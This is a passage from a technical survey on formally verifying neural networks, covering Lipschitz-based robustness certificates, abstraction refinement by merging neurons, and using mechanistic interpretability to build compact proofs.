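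The same reasoning gives a quick test for local robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, derive it from the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the runner-up. If the input moves a Euclidean distance ε, the vector of scores moves by at most L·ε. The gap closes fastest if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, L·ε/√2 each. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

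ε < margin / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant L of 1, the safe radius is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For the maximum norm, the √2 becomes 2 because both scores can move by the full L·ε.

Branch and bound has to start again for every image, but a verifier computes the Lipschitz constant only once. Checking each image then takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports that this check takes milliseconds per input, but also finds that rounding can make such certificates false.

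A single constant reflects the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so it can give too small a safe radius where the network is flatter. Suppose the example network raises an alarm when y exceeds 1.5. At (0, 0) the output is 0, so the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is exact. At (−1, 0) the output is also 0 and the certified radius is again 0.75, but the network is flat there and no permitted input within 1.5 of that point raises the alarm. A local constant, computed for a small region, would give a larger radius there but require a new calculation for each region.

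### Jumps in programs

Consider one step of a well-known number puzzle:

```c
if (n % 2 == 0) n = n / 2;
else n = 3 * n + 1;
```

The program returns 50 for an input of 100 and 304 for an input of 101. In binary, the two inputs differ only in the last bit, but that bit decides which branch runs. The jump grows with the size of the input, so no constant bounds it for all inputs. A verifier also can't infer anything about the output for 101 from tests on 100 and 102. A bit that marks a file as compressed or a user as an administrator can cause a similar jump, and in those cases the branch exists to produce it.

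A program can branch without a jump in its output. The example network's C code contains the line `if (h1 < 0) h1 = 0;`, but both branches give the same result when h1 is 0. *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) presents an automatic analysis that uses such agreement between branches to prove whole programs continuous. One intended use was checking embedded controllers that read slightly unreliable sensors.

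Sorting shows that a program full of branches can still be continuous. If the list (3.0, 3.1) changes to (3.2, 3.1), the result of the comparison flips, but the sorted list changes only from (3.0, 3.1) to (3.1, 3.2), so each entry moves by only 0.1.

Continuity alone doesn't limit how fast the output changes. The function eˣ is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant, since it gets steeper without end. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) therefore verifies a stronger property, that if the inputs change by ε, the outputs change by at most K·ε. K may depend on the size of the input but not on its values. For example, if the length of every road on a map changes by at most ε, the length of the shortest route changes by at most ε times the number of roads. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) concludes that many everyday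 programs are continuous or Lipschitz, and describes a mostly automatic way to prove it.

So continuity only partly separates networks from programs. A feed-forward ReLU network is always Lipschitz because all its parts are, whereas a program often isn't, and when it is, someone has to prove it. But the guarantee for networks is weak, because the Lipschitz constant can be enormous. In an example from Brau and colleagues, ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 on a small colour photograph, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

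### Computing the constant

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly requires finding the steepest slope among all the activation regions. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that this is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, show that for the maximum norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size, unless 3-SAT is much easier than most researchers believe.

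Jordan and Dimakis nevertheless built an exact method for small networks, called LipMIP. It uses a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and the constraints describe both the network's output and the calculation of its slope. They used it to measure how far faster methods overestimate the true constant:

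| Method | Small region around a digit image | Whole input cube, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact, 69 s | exact, 39 s |
| LipMIP without the whole-number requirement | 39% too high, 0.2 s | 362% too high, 0.03 s |
| LipSDP | 114% too high, 21 s | 39% too high, 2.7 s |
| Product of layer constants | 213% too high, under 1 ms | 997% too high, under 1 ms |

The networks had at most 70 hidden neurons, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect LipMIP to work on large image classifiers. The relaxed version did better on the small region, probably because more ReLUs are stable there. LipSDP computes one Euclidean constant for the entire input space, so using a smaller region doesn't improve its bound. Some of the product bound's error also comes from converting between norms.

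LipSDP comes from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It relies on the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. If its input changes by Δz and its output by Δh, then

(Δh)² ≤ Δh · Δz

A semidefinite program, the kind of optimisation problem used in the previous section's semidefinite relaxations, combines these inequalities into the best bound it can give for the whole network.

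The absolute value shows why this can improve on a product. One can write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with a constant of 1, but each of the two layers has a Euclidean constant of √2, so the product is 2. Call the changes in the two ReLUs' outputs Δh1 and Δh2, and let u = Δh1 − Δh2. The change in the final output is Δy = Δh1 + Δh2. Adding the inequalities for the two ReLUs and multiplying by 2 gives

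(Δy)² + u² ≤ 2u·Δx

Since 2u·Δx − u² is never more than (Δx)², the output cannot change by more than the input, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The proof works because it uses the fact that the two ReLUs' inputs have opposite signs, which the product leaves out.

According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of any method with a polynomial-time guarantee. However, it scales poorly to deep and wide networks, and its faster variants still handle much smaller networks than the product bound does.

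### Networks with a constant of 1

Another solution is to build a network for which the product bound is accurate. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, have a constant of exactly 1.

Training normally changes weights freely and would destroy this property. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep it:

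- The training objective can include a penalty for matrices that are not orthogonal. This brings the constant close to 1 but doesn't guarantee it.
- Training can adjust an unrestricted matrix θ, while the network uses a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, the result is a rotation, and training changes only its angle.
- The training algorithm can move from one orthogonal matrix to another without leaving the set.

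*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes a related design, the Sandwich layer, whose formula produces only weights that satisfy LipSDP's condition.

ReLUs work poorly in such networks because they map all negative inputs to zero, which erases the differences between them. Many designs instead take absolute values or sort pairs of numbers, which loses less of the signal. Training must also produce large margins, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 is useless if the scores of different classes are almost equal. The training objective therefore typically penalises margins below √2·ε, where ε is the radius the developers want to certify.

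Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the third method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They compared them with BRONet, a network from 2025. All radii are Euclidean, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
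| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, the largest LipNeXt network reached 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet reached 40.7% with less than a twentieth of the parameters, but it used generated training images, which LipNeXt didn't. A separate LipNeXt network, trained for a radius of 1, had a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

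These radii are small. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 brightness levels out of 255, or all of them by about 0.65 of a level each. More training data would help, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. When each pixel has its own limit, rather than the whole image sharing a Euclidean one, developers more often train networks for good interval bounds.

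The main alternative for Euclidean perturbations is randomized smoothing, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks alongside Lipschitz networks as the state of the art. It adds random noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote among the resulting predictions. The averaging makes the vote shares change smoothly, even if the original classifier's constant is huge or unknown. With noise of standard deviation σ and vote shares pA and pB for the top two classes, the safe radius is

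(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(pA) − Ψ⁻¹(pB))

Here Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64. A tool can only estimate the shares by running the network many times per image, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

### Covering the input space

A verifier can use continuity to prove properties of a network over its entire input space, if the space has few dimensions. The verifier divides the space into small cells, runs the network at the centre of each, and uses the network's Lipschitz constant to bound how much the output can vary within the cell.

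Suppose the only known Lipschitz constant for the example network is 4, from the layer product. The square divides into 16 cells of width 0.5. The highest output at any centre is 1.5, and no point is more than 0.25 from its cell's centre, so the output is at most 1.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5 everywhere. Proving y ≤ 2.1 in the same way requires cells of width 0.1, which means 400 runs of the network, one per cell. No finite grid can prove the exact bound of 2 with this constant.

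The verifier doesn't need to look inside the network, so the method works equally well for a program with a known Lipschitz constant. But with d inputs and k cells per side, the number of cells is kᵈ. At 20 cells per side, the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network require 3.2 million cells. A digit image with 784 inputs would require about 10²³⁶ cells even at two per side. Splitting only the cells whose bounds are too loose helps a great deal, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

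Control systems often have few enough variables for branch and bound. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to find a region that the system never leaves, by verifying networks that measure how far the system is from its target state, much as energy does for a swinging pendulum. For an inverted pendulum, the verified region covered 74% of the state space with Sandwich layers and about 60% with two other Lipschitz designs. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables instead of two, it covered about 5% with all three designs. The higher dimension may not be the only reason, since it may be impossible for any controller to recover the system from many of the remaining states.

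### Attention and text

Continuity helps a verifier less with transformers than with image classifiers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that ordinary dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. Attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average, and the weights depend on products of the input vectors.

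If three positions hold the numbers 0, s and −s, the products at the first position are all 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. Increasing the first number slightly shifts the weights towards s. With the simplest attention weights, the output at that position changes at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no constant bounds it for every s. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives a constant of 1/2 for the softmax function, which turns the products into weights, so softmax is not the cause.

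Limiting the size of the inputs restores a finite Lipschitz constant. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors entering its first layer are bounded. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), the constant for bounded inputs grows with the square root of the text's length. Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention based on distances instead of products, which is Lipschitz even for unbounded inputs, but its Euclidean bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

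Text poses a separate problem because it is discrete. A model turns each word into a vector, and a small ball around that vector may contain no other word. A certificate for the ball then covers only the original text. Brau and colleagues describe work from 2025 that measures distance by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and certifies a radius in those units with a single run of the model. Edit distance suits text better, but inserting the word "not" is a single edit, and it should often change a good model's answer.

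Agarwal and colleagues object more broadly that language models need sharp routing, meaning attention that selects only a few positions, and that global Lipschitz bounds suppress it. They cite earlier work but report no experiment of their own.

A calculation supports the objection for small constants. To give 99% of the weight to one of 1,000 positions, its score must exceed the others by about 11.5. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use a form of attention that has a constant of 1 when its input vectors have unit size. Without further scaling, its scores then lie between −1 and 1. They can differ by at most 2, so one position among 1,000 can get at most 0.7% of the weight. Larger vectors or a scaling factor would allow sharper attention but would also increase the constant.

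Newhouse and colleagues also measured the loss in performance. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next piece of internet text. A model with a constant of at most 10 was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They could match the ordinary model only by raising the upper bound on the constant to 10²⁶⁴, which makes any certificate worthless. On the much easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a constant below 2 did better than a published baseline, although that baseline may not have been well tuned.

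The model's true constant may be far smaller than this huge bound, since the largest internal value in a sample of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is large partly because it multiplies across layers. Transformers usually add each block's output to its input, which can double the bound every time even if the block's own constant is 1. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average instead, but this keeps the total small only if the blocks' constants stay near 1.

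*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) proves that a class of transformers that are Lipschitz by design can approximate any function in a suitable Lipschitz-constrained space. Such designs therefore need not lose expressive power beyond what the Lipschitz limit itself rules out. The theorem leaves open whether a transformer can predict language well within a small limit. The experiment on internet text suggests that this is difficult with current methods. The experiment doesn't show that blunted attention is the reason, because the limits applied to all the weight matrices, not only those used in attention.

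## How can a network be simplified when its neurons have no known meaning?

A Lipschitz constant lets a verifier ignore most of what happens inside a network. Another way to leave out detail is to verify a simpler version, built so that any property proved about it also holds for the original. If that version is too crude, the verifier restores some of the detail and tries again. This method is called abstraction refinement. A program's variables and conditions suggest which details to keep, but a network's neurons have no known meaning, so researchers have had to find other ways to decide which ones matter.

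### Abstraction refinement on a program

Consider part of a device driver that handles requests while using a lock:

```c
do {
    lock();
    seen = count;
    if (request_waiting()) {
        unlock();
        count = count + 1;
    }
} while (count != seen);
unlock();
```

The driver must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. The variable `count` can take billions of values, but its exact value is almost irrelevant to this rule. A verifier can replace the program's full state with the truth values of a few statements, called predicates. It starts with one, "the lock is held". Where this predicate doesn't determine the outcome of a test in the code, the simplified model allows both outcomes.

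A model checker then finds an apparent error. The program acquires the lock, finds no request, repeats the loop and tries to acquire the lock again. The verifier compares this path with the real code and finds a contradiction. The path sets `seen` equal to `count` and then changes neither, yet the loop repeats only if they differ. The counterexample is therefore false, or "spurious", and the contradiction suggests a second predicate, `count == seen`.

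The proof succeeds with both predicates. If there is no request, the two variables stay equal and the driver still holds the lock, so the loop ends and the last line correctly releases the lock. If there is a request, the driver has released the lock and the variables differ, so the loop repeats and can safely acquire the lock again.

Edmund Clarke and colleagues published this method in 2000 as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. Urban and Miné note that Microsoft has used it successfully on Windows device drivers, but that the refinement sometimes never ends. A verifier might add the predicate i = 1, then i = 2, and so on, without ever reaching the general statement the proof needs.

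*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi et al., 2020) explains why abstraction is hard to transfer from programs to neural networks. A program's state consists of the values of its variables, so a verifier can keep some of those details and drop the rest. A neuron holds a single number with no inner structure, and nothing in the network indicates which other neurons it belongs with.

### Refining the activation function

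In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella avoided the problem by simplifying the activation function instead of the neurons. They enclosed the sigmoid curve in a row of rectangles. For inputs from 0 to 1, for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, so one rectangle allows any output in that range. Cutting the rectangle at input 0.5 gives two smaller ones, with outputs from 0.5 to about 0.62 and from about 0.62 to 0.73. If verification finds a false counterexample, one that the real network does not produce, some rectangles are too large.

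Finer rectangles always bring the stand-in closer to the real network, whatever its neurons represent, but the number of neurons stays the same. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) describe the choice of refinement step in this method as arbitrary and say that the method handled only a few dozen neurons.

### Merging neurons by their effect on the output

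Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz's method, which later papers call CEGAR-NN, reduces the number of neurons. It assumes the network has one output y and the property has the form y ≤ c. Adding a few neurons can convert many other properties to this form.

CEGAR-NN sorts neurons by their effect on y. A neuron is "increasing" if raising its value raises y, and "decreasing" if lowering its value raises y. Many neurons do both through different connections, so the method replaces each neuron with up to four copies. It divides the outgoing connections among the copies according to the sign of the weight and the kind of neuron at the other end. The enlarged network computes the same function as the original.

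CEGAR-NN can then merge two increasing neurons in the same layer if their outgoing weights have the same sign. For each incoming connection, the merged neuron gets the larger of the two original weights, and for each outgoing connection it gets the sum of the two. Its value is at least as high as either original neuron's, so merging never lowers y. For decreasing neurons, the method takes the smaller incoming weight, which also keeps y from falling. So if y never exceeds c in the merged network, the original network also satisfies this bound.

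In the example network, h1 and h2 are both increasing, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. Their incoming weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the merged neuron would get (1, 1), and the network would become 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). But this is wrong at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where the merged network outputs 0 and the real one outputs 2. A larger weight gives a larger product only if the input is not negative. In deeper layers the inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, but here the inputs need to be shifted first. With u1 = x1 + 1 and u2 = x2 + 1, both between 0 and 2, the neurons are

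h1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 2)
h2 = ReLU(u1 − u2)

The added constants are now −2 and 0. A later method by Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, covers such constants by again taking the larger one. The result is

y ≤ 2·ReLU(u1 + u2) ≤ 8

This bound is sound, but it is twice as high as the 4 from interval analysis and four times the true maximum.

Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5. The verifier finds a counterexample in the merged network at u1 = u2 = 2, where the output is 8. In the original network, this is the point (1, 1), where y is 2, so the counterexample is false. CEGAR-NN then looks for a neuron for which the merge greatly changed both an incoming weight and the value on this input. The merge raised h2's weight on u2 from −1 to 1 and its value from 0 to 4, but left h1's incoming weights unchanged. CEGAR-NN therefore separates h2 from the merged neuron. This restores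 the original network, so the merge has not made verification any easier.

Merging is more useful in larger networks, where separating one neuron from a group of twenty leaves nineteen merged. It also introduces less error if the neurons are similar. Two neurons with incoming weights of (1, 1) and (1.01, 1), and outgoing weights of 1, could be merged with an error of at most 0.02 on the same inputs.

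This process always ends, unlike refinement with predicates, because in the worst case it restores every neuron. But a false counterexample here only helps the verifier choose which merge to undo, whereas in the lock program it led to a new statement about how the code works.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tested CEGAR-NN on the ACAS Xu networks, using the verifier Marabou to check each merged network. They compared it with Marabou alone, with a limit of 20 hours per problem:

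| Problems | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safety problems | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 robustness problems | 893 | 805 | 15 s | 0.026 s |

The medians cover only problems that both versions solved. Merging often saved a great deal of time, but it left 88 more robustness problems unsolved. The safety problems it solved required networks averaging 385 neurons, more than the original 310, because the copying step had first increased the number of hidden neurons from 300 to as many as 1,200. The robustness problems it solved required an average of 104 neurons.

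### Freezing neurons

NARv, a method by Liu and colleagues, at most doubles the network's size before merging neurons. It can also "freeze" a neuron, replacing an increasing neuron with its upper bound or a decreasing one with its lower bound. NARv then adds this constant to the constants of the next layer.

In the example network, freezing h2 at 2 gives ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2, with a maximum of 4. This bound is much better than the merged network's 8 and needs no shift. Freezing h1 as well gives the constant 4, the same bound as interval analysis. So freezing applies interval analysis to selected neurons and keeps the exact calculation for the others.

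Liu and colleagues compared NARv with CEGAR-NN on 900 ACAS Xu robustness problems at each of four distances. Both methods used Marabou as the engine and had a one-hour limit. At the largest distance, 0.04, NARv solved 886 problems, while two versions of CEGAR-NN solved 327 and 233. NARv's final networks averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons, depending on the distance, compared with 684 to 887 for CEGAR-NN. The CEGAR-NN figures are far above the 104 neurons in the original experiment, and the different distances and time limits don't obviously explain the gap.

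NARv also helped Marabou with image classifiers. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, Marabou alone solved seven of 25 problems at a distance of 0.05 within ten hours each, and NARv solved 20. At a distance of 0.02, both solved every problem, but Marabou alone was faster, averaging 60 seconds to NARv's 100. On a classifier for small colour photographs, with six layers of 100 neurons each, NARv solved seven of 12 problems at each of the two largest distances, where Marabou alone solved none.

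### Making refinement less wasteful

Each refinement normally starts a new verification from scratch. In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) reuse some of the earlier work. Suppose the verifier has proved that a merged increasing neuron is never on in a counterexample, and refinement then splits that neuron in two. Any input that turns both new neurons on would also have turned the merged neuron on, and the refined network's output is never higher than the merged network's, so the verifier can rule out the case where both are on. It stores this as a clause, much as a clause-learning solver does. The clause applies only where the search has made matching choices for the other ReLUs.

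On 1,080 ACAS Xu problems with a two-hour limit, this method timed out on 102, compared with 125 for CEGAR-NN. The search visited 21.5% fewer states on average, but managing the extra information took almost a tenth of the running time. The method also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas CEGAR-NN can use any sound and complete verifier as it is.

In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) try to avoid false counterexamples by changing the property as well as the network. Their example is the network 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), with x between 20 and 21. Its output lies between 680 and 714, so it satisfies the property y ≤ 800. The merged network, 7·ReLU(10x), outputs between 1,400 and 1,470 and violates the property. But the merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original. The original therefore satisfies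 the property if the merged output is at most 800 + 686 = 1,486, which it is.

In this example, the upper bound of 714 already proves the property without any merging, and the same is true whenever the proof on the merged network succeeds. Let U be the upper bound on the original output and L the lower bound on the merged output. The verifier has to prove that the merged output is at most c + L − U. Since the merged output is never below L, the proof can succeed only if U ≤ c, and then U already proves the property for the original network.

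The experiments fit this explanation. With simple interval bounds, the new method finished 397 ACAS Xu problems, as many as CEGAR-NN. With two methods that compute bounds more precisely, it finished 833 and 851. Across all the networks, including three that classify digits, it finished 2,674 problems with the best bounds, compared with 1,618 for CEGAR-NN. Most of this improvement probably comes from the bounds.

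### Merging neurons that behave alike

DeepAbstract, by Ashok and colleagues, groups neurons by what they do on sample inputs. It runs the network on each sample and records each neuron's values as a list. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then groups neurons with similar lists. The method keeps one neuron from each group and adds the outgoing weights of the others to its own.

Depending on the samples, DeepAbstract may merge neurons that differ on other inputs. If every sample for the example network has x2 = 0, then h1 and h2 agree on all of them, and DeepAbstract would merge the two into 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). The result matches the original network on the samples but gives 4 instead of 2 at (1, 1). To carry a proof over to the original network, the method therefore has to add an error margin to each neuron's bounds.

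Ashok and colleagues found that wide networks contain many similar neurons. In digit classifiers with six hidden layers, they could remove 13% of the neurons at a width of 100 and 62% at a width of 1,000, with almost no loss of accuracy. DeepPoly, the linear-bound verifier described earlier, did not finish within an hour on the widest network but took less than 21 minutes on its reduced version. The resulting proofs hold only for the reduced network, so a developer would have to deploy that network instead of the original.

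Proofs about the original network allowed far less merging. On a classifier with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved 197 of 200 images robust in 48 minutes. The other results show how quickly the error margins become too large:

| Neurons removed | Images proved robust for the original network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

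In the last case, DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust for the reduced network, but none of those proofs carried over.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, replace single weights with intervals. In the example network, h1 and h2 have weights of 1 and −1 on x2, so a merged neuron would have a weight w that can be anything from −1 to 1:

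y = 2·ReLU(x1 + w·x2)

The maximum is 4, and no shift is necessary. This is sound because, for any fixed input, the expression changes continuously from 2·h2 to 2·h1 as w moves from −1 to 1, so at some point it must equal h1 + h2. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal compute the output range with mixed-integer programming, and their experiments show a trade-off between precision and time. Ashok and colleagues point out that the method picks the neurons to merge at random and was tested only on ACAS Xu.

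In *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020), Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur give general conditions for merges of this kind. They allow the set of possible weights to be an octagon or a polyhedron as well as a box, and they identify which activation functions keep the merge sound. The activation has to reach intermediate values, as every continuous function does, including sigmoid and tanh. A step function that outputs only 0 or 1 would fail because when one of two such neurons is on, their sum is 1, but a merged neuron that counts twice can contribute only 0 or 2.

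These conditions show when a merge is sound, but not which neurons to merge. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) choose them separately for each property by looking for neurons with similar bounds over the whole input set. Their method removes those neurons and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer. For instance, if x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.52 and x2 between −0.01 and 0.01, both h1 and h2 lie between 0.49 and 0.53. Replacing both with that range gives an output between 0.98 and 1.06, which is wider than the true range of 1 to 1.04.

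Merging neurons with similar values works for any activation applied to one neuron at a time. It suits sigmoid networks, where many neurons output almost exactly 0 or 1 for a given image, and convolutional networks, where neurons for neighbouring pixels often have similar values. Ladner and Althoff report that it can reduce a network to a fraction of its neurons and shorten verification by a similar proportion. They report that earlier clustering with formal error bounds keeps 80–90% of the neurons. However, a new property usually requires a new reduced network.

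### Why merging has not won competitions

No tool based on neuron merging has won a recent edition of VNN-COMP. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, relies on linear bounds and branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues rank CORA, the toolbox that includes Ladner and Althoff's reduction method, sixth of 13, but that rank reflects the whole toolbox and not the reduction method alone.

One likely reason is that the difficulty depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons rather than the total number. The easiest neurons to merge are those whose outputs barely change over the input set, but most of these are stable and so would never need a split. Removing them saves only arithmetic that graphics processors already do quickly.

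Merging also discards relations that other methods keep. In the example network, merging gives an upper bound of 4 or 8, while linear bounds give 3 and a few splits give the exact answer. According to Cohen and colleagues, a smaller network is less accurate and tends to need more rounds of refinement, which can take longer than verifying the original network.

Most of the published gains were also measured against slower tools. Marabou, the engine in most of these experiments, was not among the 2026 entrants. The ACAS Xu experiments allowed between one and 20 hours per problem, while the best tools in 2026 met a limit of about two minutes, though some of the problems differed. None of these experiments tested whether merging would speed up α,β-CROWN.

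### Smaller proofs and explanations

Merging neurons can make proofs smaller as well as speed up verification. Verifiers sometimes contain bugs, so a user may want a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For a true property, Marabou produces a proof tree with a branch for every case it considered, and this tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the proof into two parts. One part proves the property for a merged network, and the other proves that the merged network's possible outputs include all of the original's. The second part can be very short. In the paper's example, three neurons have ranges of [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output,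 which a checker can confirm just by repeating the multiplication.

To save time, the verifier would produce a proof only after finding a merged network that satisfies the property. Elboher and colleagues expect the proofs to be much smaller, but they present only a design and have not yet measured it. If most of the removed neurons are stable, the number of cases, and therefore the size of the proof tree, may shrink less than the network.

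Merging can also help explain a network's decisions. A set of inputs is a sufficient explanation if fixing their values guarantees the same classification no matter how the other inputs vary within a given distance. Suppose the example network raises an alarm when y exceeds 1.5. It raises no alarm at (−1, 0), and x1 = −1 alone is a sufficient explanation because both ReLUs then output 0 for every permitted x2.

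*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) proves that any explanation sufficient for a merged network is also sufficient for the original. A tool can therefore search for explanations on the smaller network, which helps because it may have to test many sets of inputs. The reverse does not hold, so if the merged network is too crude, its explanations may need more inputs than the original's would. These explanations identify the pixels or measurements that determine a decision, but they don't show what the neurons in between mean.

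## Can interpretability research supply the missing meaning?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal values, what algorithm the network runs. Researchers divide the network into components, such as single neurons or small groups of them, and test how each one affects the output. People proving a program correct use the programmer's understanding of it to choose which intermediate statements to try. The hypothesis is that an explanation of how a network computes its answers can similarly guide the choice of statements in a proof about the network.

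An "explanation" may be a label, a faithful account or a predicate. In the example network, someone might label h1 "both inputs are high", which fits the input (1, 1) but not (1, −0.5), where h1 is also on. A faithful account correctly describes the whole computation, which outputs the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. A useful predicate in a proof must hold for every permitted input and help to establish the property. The inequalities h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 do both for the property y ≤ 2.

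A predicate doesn't have to mean anything to a person. Verifiers find inequalities like these by algebra alone, so interpretability helps only if it leads to predicates that algorithms miss or take too long to find.

### Proofs based on an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the hypothesis on a task with an exact definition, which is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, one attention head and no other layers. On average, the models answered correctly for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

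The models all solved the task in much the same way. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, and increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. A 50 gets about 93% of the attention when the other three numbers are all 47, but only about 53% when they are all 49.

The property to prove was a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off between the length of a proof, measured by the arithmetic needed to compute the bound, and the tightness of the bound:

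| Proof strategy | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A convexity argument shows that if the model is right on the relevant simple inputs, it is also right on inputs that mix them. The sub-cubic proof avoids going through all such triples by treating all numbers well below the largest alike and assuming that each has the worst effect any of them could have.

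The regrouping step shows how an explanation can tighten a bound. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but varying more than two variables at a time takes too much compute. Minimising f and g separately may give y two different values, which is impossible in the real network. If f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 1, the true sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −1. Someone who knows that g barely depends on z can remove most of this error by moving g's average over z into the first term.

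A wrong explanation weakens the bound but cannot make such a proof unsound, because Gross and colleagues proved that each strategy gives a valid bound for any weights. Similarly, a language model's wrong guess at a loop invariant only makes a program proof fail. Gross and colleagues also found that the same strategy tended to give tighter bounds on models that matched the explanation more closely, though the relationship was loose.

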